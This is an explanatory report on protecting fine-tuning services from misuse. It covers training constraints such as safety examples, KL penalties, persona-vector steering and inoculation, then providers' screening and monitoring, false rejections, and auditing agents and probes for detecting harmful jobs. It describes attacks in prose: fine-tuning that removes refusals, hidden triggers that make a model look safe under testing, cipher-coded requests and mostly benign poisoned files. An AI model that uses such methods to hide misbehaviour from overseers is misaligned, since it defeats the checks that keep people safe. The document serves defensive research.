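Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping training early is a solution. In their experiments with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, performance on the coding task kept improving after misalignment appeared, so stopping before then would have left the customer with a model that did the task less well. The two teams used different models and tests, and they also differ on how much lost performance is acceptable.

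The task in all these experiments was itself harmful: writing insecure code or giving reckless advice. Stopping training early preserves most of that skill and only prevents it from spreading into other behaviour. It would also come too late for openly harmful examples, which removed most of Llama 2's refusals in four updates.

### Adding safety examples

A provider can mix examples of its own into the customer's training file. The training then tries to minimise

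loss = user loss + λ × safety loss

A loss measures how low a probability the model assigns to the example answers, so it falls as the model learns them. The user loss is calculated on the customer's examples and the safety loss on the provider's, which typically pair harmful requests with refusals. The number λ sets how much the safety examples count, and adding more safety examples has much the same effect as raising λ.

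In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested whether adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data would preserve GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. When they fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples alone, its harmful-response rate was 91.8%. Adding 10 safety examples reduced the rate to 72.1%, and adding 100 reduced it to 23.0%. When they used the harmless Alpaca data instead, adding 1,000 safety examples reduced the rate from 31.8% to 22.1%. In both cases, the model remained less safe than it had been before fine-tuning. The researchers did not measure how well the model still learned the customer's task.

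The choice of examples makes a difference. Kaczér and colleagues added ordinary helpful answers instead of refusals, and developed a way to pick the most useful ones. They first trained several misaligned models on purpose. They then calculated each candidate answer's loss in the original model and its average loss in the misaligned models, and gave it the score

(misaligned loss − original loss) / original loss

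An answer scores highly if it is likely under the original model and unlikely under the misaligned models, so training on it should move a model away from misalignment. A small constant in the denominator of the score keeps very low losses from distorting the ranking. Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out.

They then added enough of the selected examples to equal 5% of the customer's data. In the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, this reduced emergent misalignment by 94.3% on average across four harmful datasets. The drawbacks were slightly more computing and some incoherent answers, though fewer than with no constraint at all. The model learned harmless tasks about as well as before, including arithmetic with redefined symbols and questions in Faroese, a language in which it had little ability.

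But mixed data can hide misbehaviour instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the training code, the figure rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, it was still 22.3%.

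In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Kaczér and colleagues asked each of their test questions in three formats, which only partly guards against missing misalignment that depends on context, because a tester may not know which context to try.

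### Penalising distance from the original model

Another constraint makes the training pay for every departure from the original model:

loss = user loss + λ × D(new model, original model)

D is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities to every next token and grows as those probabilities move apart. At each training step, the service runs the customer's examples through both the original model and the one being trained, then compares their predictions. If the service trains an adapter, it doesn't need a second copy of the model, because it can temporarily switch the adapter off to get the original model's predictions.

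In the tests by Kaczér and colleagues, the penalty reduced misalignment from 26% to 2% after training on bad security advice. But it discourages all change alike, which can prevent a model from learning an unusual task. When the researchers gave arithmetic symbols new meanings, models got 30% to 38% of the problems right after ordinary fine-tuning, and at most 1% after fine-tuning with the penalty. The penalty did not hurt performance on the Faroese task, so it is unclear how much it would affect a typical customer.

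*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared several constraints in nine set-ups. In each, the data taught a wanted trait alongside an unwanted one, such as answering in French and giving dangerous advice. The KL penalty was the worst constraint overall, even though the researchers picked the best of three strengths for each set-up. The penalty's protection may also be short-lived. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding that a little further training without it is enough for misalignment to spread.

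Because safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, Qi and colleagues designed a penalty in 2024 that is strict there and lenient afterwards. In ordinary training, every token of an example answer pulls on the weights. Their method multiplies each token's pull by

w = 2σ(β × (log p_original − log p_new))

Here p_original and p_new are the probabilities that the two models give to the token, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. At the start of training the two models are identical, so w is 1 and has no effect. As the new model makes the token more probable, w shrinks and training gradually stops raising the token's probability.

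The number β determines how quickly this happens. The researchers set it to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training has made a token ten times as probable as it was originally, the token's influence on training falls to 2% of normal if it is third in the answer, but only to 89% if it is thirtieth.

Qi and colleagues tested this against three harmful training sets and three harmless tasks. The figures below are for Llama 2.

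| Training data | Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | Harmful-response rate | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Harmful answers tied to a hidden trigger | Harmful-response rate with the trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Summaries of chats (harmless) | Harmful-response rate | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Summaries of chats (harmless) | Task score | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| School mathematics (harmless) | Task score | 41.7 | 37.4 |

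The model lost about a tenth of its mathematics score, while a second model, Google's Gemma, lost nothing on the same task. These are the strongest results here against openly harmful data, and the reductions are much too large to be due to chance. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) objects that methods protecting the first tokens often need their settings adjusted by hand, and that they behave inconsistently on borderline requests.

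### Blocking directions

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with many dimensions, where a concept often corresponds to a direction. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) prevents training from using particular directions.

The provider first identifies the directions that go with an unwanted concept. During training, it removes the part of the activations that lies along them. For a single direction v of length 1, the activations h become

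h − (h · v)v

where h · v measures how far h points along v. Since the concept is missing from the activations, the model has to find another way to fit the customer's examples.

Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models and harmed task performance less than stopping training early did. The method is laborious because someone must train an interpretation tool for each model and work out what the directions mean. In the nine set-ups that Riché and colleagues compared, CAFT was on average less effective than the better alternatives.

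CAFT restricts activations, so it affects the weights only indirectly. Li and colleagues list direct limits on how the weights can change as a separate kind of defence. Such limits might work because different harmful tasks seem to change the weights in similar directions, though the evidence Schreiber and Goldstein cite comes from models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

Limiting the number of directions in which fine-tuning can change a model is not enough to prevent misalignment. A rank-1 adapter can add only one direction of change to each matrix it adapts, yet Betley and colleagues report that a single rank-1 adapter can produce emergent misalignment. A provider would have to know which directions to block. Another method adjusts an adapter's directions, but only as a repair after training.

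### Steering with persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. To find the vector for "evil", researchers ask the model a set of questions twice, once with an instruction to be evil and once with an instruction to be helpful. They average the activations over each group of answers and subtract one average from the other:

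persona vector = average activations (evil) − average activations (helpful)

One use is to subtract the vector while the finished model is answering, which suppresses the trait. Preventative steering does something less obvious. The provider adds the vector during fine-tuning, making the model more evil while it learns, and removes it before the customer uses the model:

activations during training = h + α × persona vector

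The number α sets the strength. The method works because the vector already supplies the trait that the bad data would teach, so training needs to change the weights less to produce it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as relieving the model of the need to shift in that direction.

Providers can also use persona vectors to flag training data before training starts. If the answers in a customer's file lie much further along the "evil" vector than the model's own answers would, the provider has a reason to inspect the file. Schreiber and Goldstein mention a related check that compares how the weights change during training with a known direction of misalignment, though researchers have tried it only on models with 7 billion weights.

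Kaczér and colleagues found that preventative steering reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 96.6%, slightly more than their selected examples did. The model still learned the harmless tasks as well as before when it had example answers to copy. Reinforcement learning without a constraint raised a small model's score on school mathematics from 66% to 91%, but with the evil vector added at the same strength as in the other tests, the score fell to 38%. A provider that offers reinforcement fine-tuning therefore could not simply apply the method to every job.

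Steering can also change behaviour it was not meant to affect. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three open-weight models on data that taught them to make things up, while steering them with the matching vector. The models still made things up most of the time, but they refused many more harmful requests. On one standard test, the harmful-response rate of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. The training data had weakened refusals considerably, so some of the improvement probably came from repairing that damage.

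The vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, had smaller and less consistent effects. In a Llama model, the harmful-response rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test and fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. Tang and colleagues ran each experiment once, so these small changes could be due to chance. General-knowledge scores hardly changed across the experiments, so a provider that checked only those scores would have missed the changes in refusals.

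Inoculation prompting applies the same idea through a standing instruction that tells the model to misbehave during training. The provider removes the instruction afterwards. Anthropic has used the technique to train its own models, and it reportedly reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions resembling the one used in training can bring the misbehaviour back, even if they mean the opposite.

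Inoculation prompting also works only if the model follows the instruction, so it can't be used for many of the traits a provider most wants to block. Riché and colleagues instead train one adapter on the unwanted trait alone, attach it while a second adapter learns from the customer's data, and then discard the first. In one test, the training data demonstrated both writing in capital letters and hate speech, which the original model refused to produce. Inoculation adapters kept the model from learning the hate speech, but inoculation prompting did not. On average, the adapters gave the best trade-offs in the comparison, but the results varied so much that the size of their advantage is uncertain.

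### Careless and determined customers

Most of these experiments simulate a customer who causes harm by accident. Kaczér and colleagues, for example, wanted to stop misbehaviour from spreading, and counted it a success if the model still learned the narrow skill in its training data. The table shows how often their 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to general questions and to questions in the field where its training data gave bad advice.

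| Constraint | Legal advice: general questions | Legal advice: legal questions | Medical advice: general questions | Medical advice: medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 22.7% | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| Selected examples | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.5% | 52.4% |
| KL penalty | 2.2% | 8.7% | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Persona vector | 1.0% | 3.9% | 0.2% | 29.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 16.5% | 18.1% | 9.8% | 52.5% |

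Adding selected examples almost eliminated the general misbehaviour but left the bad legal and medical advice intact. If a fraudster had trained the model to write scam messages, the same result would mean that the constraint had failed. The KL penalty and the persona vector suppressed part of the narrow skill as well as the general misbehaviour. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a disadvantage, and it would be one for a firm that trains a model to write phishing drills, but it might help a provider prevent fraud. None of their datasets taught fraud, so this is untested.

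The two studies led by Qi assumed a customer who wants to remove the safeguards, but the researchers chose the harmful data before applying the defence. A determined customer could find out how the defence works and change the data in response. None of the tests of constraints described here included a customer who did this.

A customer who fine-tunes a model for harmful purposes could also try to hide the damage. In a 2023 study, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that answered only 4.2% of harmful requests in a normal test, but 63.3% when the requests contained a hidden trigger. A provider that tested this model without knowing the trigger would have thought it nearly as safe as the original.

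Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely stopped attacks from another.

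## The checks providers run, as documented and as customers report them

Besides constraining training, providers may screen the training file, test the finished model before release and monitor it in use. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists these three kinds of check as current practice. If a check reveals abuse, the provider can act against the customer's account.

Consider how these checks would treat the file of fake bank emails that either a phishing-drill firm or a criminal gang might upload.

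### Screening the training file

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two automatic checks for customers who fine-tune GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4. Before training starts, the first check screens the training file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If any of this content exceeds a set severity level, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. Microsoft doesn't charge for the failed job.

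Fraud is not one of the four categories. A polite email asking someone to confirm their account details contains no violence, sex, hate or self-harm, so the documented check would probably let the bank emails through. Microsoft may run other checks that it doesn't describe.

Customers can't adjust the limits used to screen training files. Microsoft allows some approved organisations to change the content filters on a model they have deployed, but this doesn't affect the screening. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes an organisation that had this approval and still couldn't train a classifier, a model that sorts material into categories, because Microsoft's check had found violence in the examples. The organisation couldn't remove those examples because the classifier needed them.

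OpenAI screens training files too. It tells customers whose files it rejects that the file contains "too many examples" that violate its usage policies, or that the file is intended to produce answers that would violate them. The wording suggests that OpenAI tolerates some bad examples, but the company doesn't tell customers how many. Its usage policies are broader than Microsoft's four categories and cover illicit activity in general, so this check is more likely to catch the bank emails, but it could also stop the phishing-drill firm.

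### Testing the finished model

Microsoft runs its second check after training, by holding simulated conversations with the fine-tuned model and looking for harmful answers in the same four categories. If the model gives too many, the customer can't deploy it, and Microsoft again names the categories and doesn't charge for the training.

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company tests all fine-tuned models in 13 categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm and sensitive data, and sets a pass threshold for each. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and lists the failed categories in the job's record.

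The category closest to fraud is "illicit", which covers advice or instructions on committing illicit acts, and OpenAI gives the example "how to shoplift". A model trained on the bank emails might still refuse to explain shoplifting, and the emails themselves are not advice on how to commit a crime. Kaczér and colleagues showed that a model can keep a narrow harmful skill while behaving well on general questions, so a broad safety test could pass a model that is good at one kind of fraud.

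A customer published the log of one OpenAI job in the forum thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. OpenAI's system validated the files in seven seconds and trained the model for 47 minutes. It then began evaluating the model against the usage policies, using a test whose name suggests it measures refusals. The test stopped after 11 minutes because of an internal error. Two more attempts also failed, and so did the job. Other customers reported the same problem with unrelated datasets, some of which they described as harmless. A job can therefore fail because of an error in the check rather than a problem with the customer's data.

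### What other services document

Amazon sells access to its own and other companies' models through its Bedrock service. The April 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* mentioned automated tests of fine-tuned models' answers. Unlike Microsoft, Amazon warned customers that they might have to pay for a fine-tuning job that failed these tests. It also said that it might run its classifiers on fine-tuned models in use. A November version, on the website of Amazon's European cloud, no longer mentions fine-tuning. Amazon may have changed the checks themselves or only its description of them.

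Google's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* covers the process from preparing a dataset to trying out the finished model, but describes no safety screening of either. Customers can request an automatic evaluation, but they choose what it measures, and Google's example is the fluency of the answers. Google may screen these jobs without describing it in the guide.

The terms for Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's training service for open-weight models, commit the company to even less. The *Service Terms of Use* give it "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' data and use of the service, by automated or manual review. It can suspend a customer immediately for breaking its rules. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers the company's own models, forbids scams and phishing. But customers can download the weights of some models they have fine-tuned, and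 the company can't see what they do with those models afterward.

These services matter more as OpenAI withdraws from fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Model optimization* confirms that new customers can no longer use its fine-tuning platform, while existing customers can start training jobs for some more months. Their fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models, so OpenAI will have to keep monitoring them after the last training job.

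### Monitoring the model in use

Once the bank-email model is running, the provider can see what the customer asks for and what the model writes. Microsoft lists the same four risks as before for its default filters, plus protected material and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions to hijack a model. Fraud is missing from this list as well.

According to Microsoft, its abuse monitoring uses classifiers to label harmful text and rate its severity, and a second system to score the customer's pattern of use. The score rises if harmful content is frequent or severe, or if the behaviour looks deliberate, as with repeated jailbreak attempts. An AI model usually reviews a sample of the flagged material. Microsoft's employees may review the material if the automated review's confidence is too low.

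If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer and usually lets them explain the behaviour or stop it. For the phishing-drill firm, this may be the first chance to show that a bank hired it. Microsoft can suspend or end access if the customer does nothing, or if the abuse is severe or keeps happening. AWS also emails customers with questions about their use of the service, and may suspend those who don't answer.

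OpenAI documents a similar process for businesses that use GPT-5 through its API. It classifies requests by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches a high level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

OpenAI asks businesses to attach a safety identifier to each request, so that it need not cut off a whole organisation when one of its app's thousands of users is a criminal. The identifier is a fixed code for each end user. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* advises businesses to create it by hashing a username or email address, which produces a string that doesn't reveal the original.

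OpenAI can then respond to one person's behaviour. It may delay an answer while it runs extra checks, and if the answer fails them, the user receives nothing. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has violated its policies, it blocks the identifier completely. It currently has no way to unblock one, so a mistake is hard to correct. The business has to keep the blocked person from opening a new account.

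Safety identifiers help an honest business deal with a dishonest user, but they are optional and the business creates them itself. They therefore offer little protection against a reseller like Kriminal, which has no reason to help OpenAI find the people it sells to.

The process may not do much about fraud with fine-tuned models either. Suspicious biological or chemical activity is the only ground OpenAI currently gives for restricting an identifier. OpenAI also says the process is for GPT-5 and later models, but the models it lists for fine-tuning are versions of the older GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. It may monitor those in other ways.

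### Noticing fraud when nobody trains a model

When a fraudster steers a model with instructions rather than fine-tuning, the provider has no training file to screen and no new model to test. It has to find the fraud in the conversations, and a single message is often not enough to reveal it.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a friendly telephone script that sells a savings product, answers common doubts and mentions that the offer ends on Friday. An honest salesperson could use the same script as a scammer whose product doesn't exist. The difference is in what happens to the customer's money, so even a perfect classifier couldn't tell the two apart from the message.

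The rest of the conversation might suggest that a harmless-looking script is meant for fraud, for example if the same person later wants a forged bank statement or an excuse to give a customer who is asking for their money back. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this problem in connection with violence, where a message can seem harmless until OpenAI considers it alongside the rest of a long conversation or the user's other conversations.

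OpenAI looks for such signs with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Trained employees then assess flagged conversations in context, including the user's behaviour over time, because the automated systems may not fully capture intent. OpenAI was describing how it handles violence, but the same approach suits fraud, which often takes weeks and many messages.

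A provider can learn more from patterns across an account than from a single conversation. Translating a romantic message is an ordinary request, but much less so in an account that also produces fake legal notices. The Poipet network used ChatGPT for both. A provider could also notice that one user writes as several people with different life stories, though a novelist might do that too.

A group can use one account for translations and another for images, so that neither account shows everything the group is doing. A provider could connect the accounts by looking for things they share, such as a payment card or the same unusual script. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. It doesn't publish the signals it uses to link accounts, and publishing them would make them easier to avoid.

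Standing instructions can be easier to find than an occasional bad request. Kriminal's suppliers, for example, receive the same instructions with every request, so a supplier that identified them once could search for them in other accounts.

Google also starts with automated classifiers, and may log a customer's prompts for review if the classifiers detect suspicious activity. For its Gemini API, Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans for material such as hate speech, harassment and dangerous content, followed by manual checks of projects that repeatedly look suspicious. Both procedures rely on the automated step to flag the right customers, so a fraudster whose requests all resemble normal sales work may never reach a human reviewer.

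### Innocent files that fail

Customers on OpenAI's developer forum have complained for years that its checks reject harmless training data. In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic described training GPT-4o mini to classify political debate, using examples that contained some crude language. OpenAI blocked the file, although an earlier version of the task had worked with GPT-3.5. The academic then tried a public research dataset of political statements from Twitter, and OpenAI blocked that too. Another customer reported the same problem with election campaign emails.

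Many customers had tested their files beforehand with OpenAI's public moderation tool, which labels harmful text. One customer removed the 17 of 900 examples that the tool flagged, but OpenAI still rejected the rest. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* had no examples flagged even at a very strict setting, but couldn't train any of the GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o models on the file. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, another customer asked whether OpenAI applies a hidden threshold to the file as a whole. OpenAI did not reply in the thread.

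OpenAI has good reason to check training data more strictly than ordinary text, because data that passes a moderation tool can still weaken a model's safeguards. Some customers who complained may have had such data without knowing it.

Other reports are harder to explain this way. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analysing it. When the model failed OpenAI's tests, the customer retrained on an older dataset that had previously passed, with the same settings and random seed, and that model failed too. Someone replied in the thread that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, and suggested waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job.

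The reply suggests a fault in OpenAI's system, since an update would not have been the obvious response to a model failing by chance. A model close to the threshold might pass one test and fail the next, because even a single finished model's safety score varies, as Fraser and colleagues found. The reply still makes this case stronger evidence of a wrongful rejection than most of the others, which rest only on the customer's description of the data.

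Several customers objected to the explanations as much as to the rejections. OpenAI's message about a blocked file didn't identify the flagged lines, so some people split their files and submitted the pieces one at a time. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, made the same complaint about Microsoft, which had found violence in training data that included scenes from films and television. Identifying the lines would help an honest customer fix a file, but it would also help someone revise a harmful file until it passed.

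The advice customers receive may not fit their work. OpenAI's support team told the academic to review the data and remove anything problematic, but deleting the rude political posts would have made the results impossible to compare with earlier ones. People who build moderation tools have a similar difficulty, because their models must learn from the material they are meant to detect. One forum user warned that the file check can also reject examples in which the model refuses a harmful request. If so, it could block customers from adding the kind of safety examples that Qi and colleagues tested.

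Customers also struggled to get decisions reviewed. One who wanted to train a personal therapy assistant wrote in *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal* that there was apparently no way to appeal. Another asked OpenAI to exempt a dataset and had heard nothing almost three weeks later. OpenAI reviews appeals of account bans. When a fine-tuned model fails a check, OpenAI's guide explains how to find the failed categories and suggests improving the training data, but doesn't mention an appeal.

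Mistakes in these checks can delay customers even if they don't pay for the training. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, thomas11 complained that OpenAI had found harassment in a $500 job whose training data covered a specialised programming language. OpenAI's automated support replied that OpenAI had never charged for the job because the job had failed. By then, thomas11 had spent a week trying to fine-tune again, with the job stuck at file validation.

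### Error rates and other missing figures

These complaints show that false positives occur, but not how often. People whose jobs go smoothly rarely write about it on a forum, and readers can't inspect the rejected files. A customer with bad intentions could also claim that their data was harmless.

Only the providers have the figures that would show how well their checks work. OpenAI's and Microsoft's documentation doesn't give the checks' detection or false positive rates, the number of jobs refused, how often refusals turn out to be wrong, or the number and outcomes of appeals. OpenAI doesn't give its pass thresholds either, so a customer can't tell whether a model failed narrowly or badly. Researchers have measured detection rates for their own checks, but on datasets they put together themselves.

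The missing figures matter because harmful jobs are probably rare. Suppose customers submit 10,000 jobs, 10 of them harmful. A check with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would stop nine harmful jobs and about 100 harmless ones. More than nine in ten refusals would be mistakes, even though the check classifies about 99% of jobs correctly. If 500 of the jobs were harmful, the same check would stop 450 of them and 95 harmless ones. An outsider who knew only the number of refusals couldn't tell which case was closer to the truth.

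### The cost to privacy

Training files can contain medical notes, legal documents or customers' complaints, and the provider has to process all of them to look for the few that teach fraud. Microsoft tests each fine-tuned model in a private workspace in the customer's chosen region, doesn't store the training data for this purpose, and records only whether the customer may deploy the model. This protects customers' privacy, but if a model is later used in a fraud, nobody can tell from the check's records how close the model came to failing.

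Monitoring a model in use is more intrusive because the provider can only detect a pattern if it keeps some record of earlier requests. Microsoft stores flagged prompts and answers separately for each customer resource. Its employees need a manager's approval and a secured computer to read them. For services in the European Economic Area, the reviewers also work there.

Customers with highly confidential data can apply to have Microsoft stop storing their prompts for human review. Microsoft warns that this may make its abuse detection less accurate. It can still have an AI model review the material as it passes through, and if this points to severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again. The exemption would be as valuable to a fraudster as to a hospital, so the risk of misuse depends heavily on how carefully Microsoft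 vets applicants.

Amazon has started keeping more customer traffic. In April 2026, it told Bedrock customers that it didn't store their prompts or the models' answers, and that no human reviewed them. By November, according to AWS, it was keeping flagged traffic for up to 30 days for most of the OpenAI models it offers. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it was keeping all traffic for up to 30 days, and its employees could review any that classifiers flagged. Some customers can get an exemption, but for the Claude models the exemption lasts only until the end of 2026.

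## Experiments on detecting harmful fine-tuning

In a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Davies and colleagues showed that checking training examples one at a time is limited in principle, because individually harmless examples can still teach a model to help with harm. Other researchers have built checks that cover the whole fine-tuning job, meaning the training file, the model before and after training, and the differences between the two versions. A company that hosts fine-tuning has access to all of these.

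Two rates describe how well such a check works. The detection rate is the share of harmful jobs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent jobs it flags. Most checks produce a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which a job counts as suspicious. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

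### An agent that audits the job

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI agent investigate each fine-tuning job before anyone could use the new model. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with general instructions and no extra training. It could read the customer's training file and question both the original model and the fine-tuned one. It then wrote a report and gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

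The agent had up to six tools. It could read individual lines of the training file, or request a summary of the whole file, which a cheaper model produced by reading 100 examples at a time and picking out suspicious ones. It could ask both models the same question and compare their answers. It could run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, or a version adapted to the training file, for example with a standing instruction that appears in the file. It could also write and run short programs, which it mostly used to encode and decode text.

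Many of the harmful models in the experiment looked fairly safe on the standard test, as did the model with a hidden trigger that Qi and colleagues trained in 2023. An agent that has read the training file can guess how the customer plans to use the model and test the model that way.

Egler and colleagues used OpenAI's hosted service to fine-tune versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 into eight harmful and five harmless models. The harmful ones were based on attacks from earlier research, and OpenAI's checks had stopped none of them. Several of these models lost their safeguards only when given a particular instruction, a trigger or a coded request. One training file was 99% ordinary data, and another contained only number sequences generated by a misaligned model. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the harmful files. In the file that was 99% ordinary, it flagged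 some of the ordinary examples but none of the harmful ones.

The benign models were fine-tuned on everyday instructions, general conversations, protein data, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones per set.

| Tools | Detection rate with no false positives | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
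|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| File, questions and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| File, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| File, questions, adapted test and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same four tools and programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

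The training file was the most useful single source, and questioning the models was almost useless without it. With the fullest set of tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate. More tools did not always help. The detection rate rose to more than 40% when the agent had either the summary or the adapted test alone, but fell to 4.2% when it had both.

The small number of innocent audits probably explains much of this, since a 1% false positive rate in 100 audits is a single false alarm. With the fullest set of tools, a threshold of 9 flagged 90 of the 160 harmful audits and one innocent audit. A threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm would have caught only 10 of the harmful ones. A few more high scores for innocent models would therefore have sharply lowered the headline detection rate. This may have happened with the set that detected 4.2%,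 since it did about as well as the fullest set when both were allowed a 5% false positive rate.

The 100 audits of benign models also covered only five distinct models. Auditing the same model 20 times shows how consistent the agent is, but gives little evidence of how it would treat a sixth. Even if all 100 audits had been independent, one false alarm would be compatible with an actual false positive rate from almost zero to about 5%.

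Researchers often summarise how well a check works with one number, the AUROC. This is the probability that the check gives a randomly chosen harmful model a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC can be misleading for a provider that needs very few false alarms. Using the training file alone gave an AUROC of 0.849, while using the fullest set of tools gave 0.811. But at a 1% false positive rate, the fullest set detected more than twice as many harmful jobs.

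### What the agent caught and what it got wrong

With the fullest set of tools and a threshold of 9, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least once. In one audit it looked at three training examples, worked out the code they used, wrote a harmful request in that code and decoded the model's harmful answer. The summary tool helped it find the 1% of the file that was harmful when the rest was mostly ordinary. The agent did worst on the number sequences, which give a reader almost no evidence of harm.

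Some of the agent's false alarms had a reasonable basis. The model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very coherently. The agent also treated the protein data as false medical information and the teaching code as a possible source of exploits. A criminal could use the same material, as with the phishing-drill firm's bank emails. Egler and colleagues point out that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a benign model too.

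An audit using only the training file and questions took about 24 steps and cost about $1, while the fine-tuning itself cost an average of $120. The other tools cost extra. In another version of the experiment, ten agents with those two tools audited the same job, and an eleventh read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. This detected 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. It would cost at least ten times as much as a single agent's audit, which is still a small part of the price of an average job.

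Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 as the auditor, with detection rates of 20.3% and 16.6% at a 1% false positive rate when both had only the file and questions. Both models are now old, and a newer one might detect more, but people who design harmful training files also have better models to work with. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their agent and failed, but they expect a skilled attacker could succeed.

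### Having the model describe its training

An auditor has to guess what a model has learned and then test the guess. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get the model to describe what it had learned instead. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, giving each a known behaviour, such as playing down fire safety risks. They then trained a single adapter that makes these copies describe their behaviour when asked. A provider could attach the same adapter to a customer's fine-tuned version of that model.

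The researchers tested the adapter on nine models that answered harmful requests only in code. The adapter's training had not involved codes or the removal of refusals. Another model condensed each model's answers into five guesses about what that model had learned, and an attempt counted as a success if any of the five was right. The average success rate was 57.8%, and at least one of five attempts succeeded for seven of the nine models. These models reported that they no longer refused, but did not mention the code.

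This success rate looks similar to the auditing agent's 56.2%, but it has no corresponding false positive rate for innocent jobs. Shenoy and colleagues say false positives are common because the adapter often makes models claim behaviours they do not have. The models' answers could give an auditor ideas about what to test, but would be a poor reason to refuse a job.

### Probes on internal activations

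Some checks, like persona vectors, use a model's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read them. In its usual form, it calculates

score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. A provider can run a probe on each request at little extra cost, because the model computes the activations anyway.

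In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) built CIFR, a benchmark for attacks in which a customer teaches a model a code and then uses that code to make harmful requests. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on each of seven codes, some of which hide the message in ordinary-looking text, and fine-tuned other copies on harmless data.

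The probe read the activations at the last token of each request, in one of the model's middle layers. The researchers trained it on several fine-tuned models, including models for four of the codes, so that it would learn signs of harm that do not depend on one customer's training. They tested it on new requests in those four codes and in three codes that were not in its training data. The table gives the share of harmful coded requests that each check detected.

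| Check | Four codes used to train the probe | Three new codes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100% for each | 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% |
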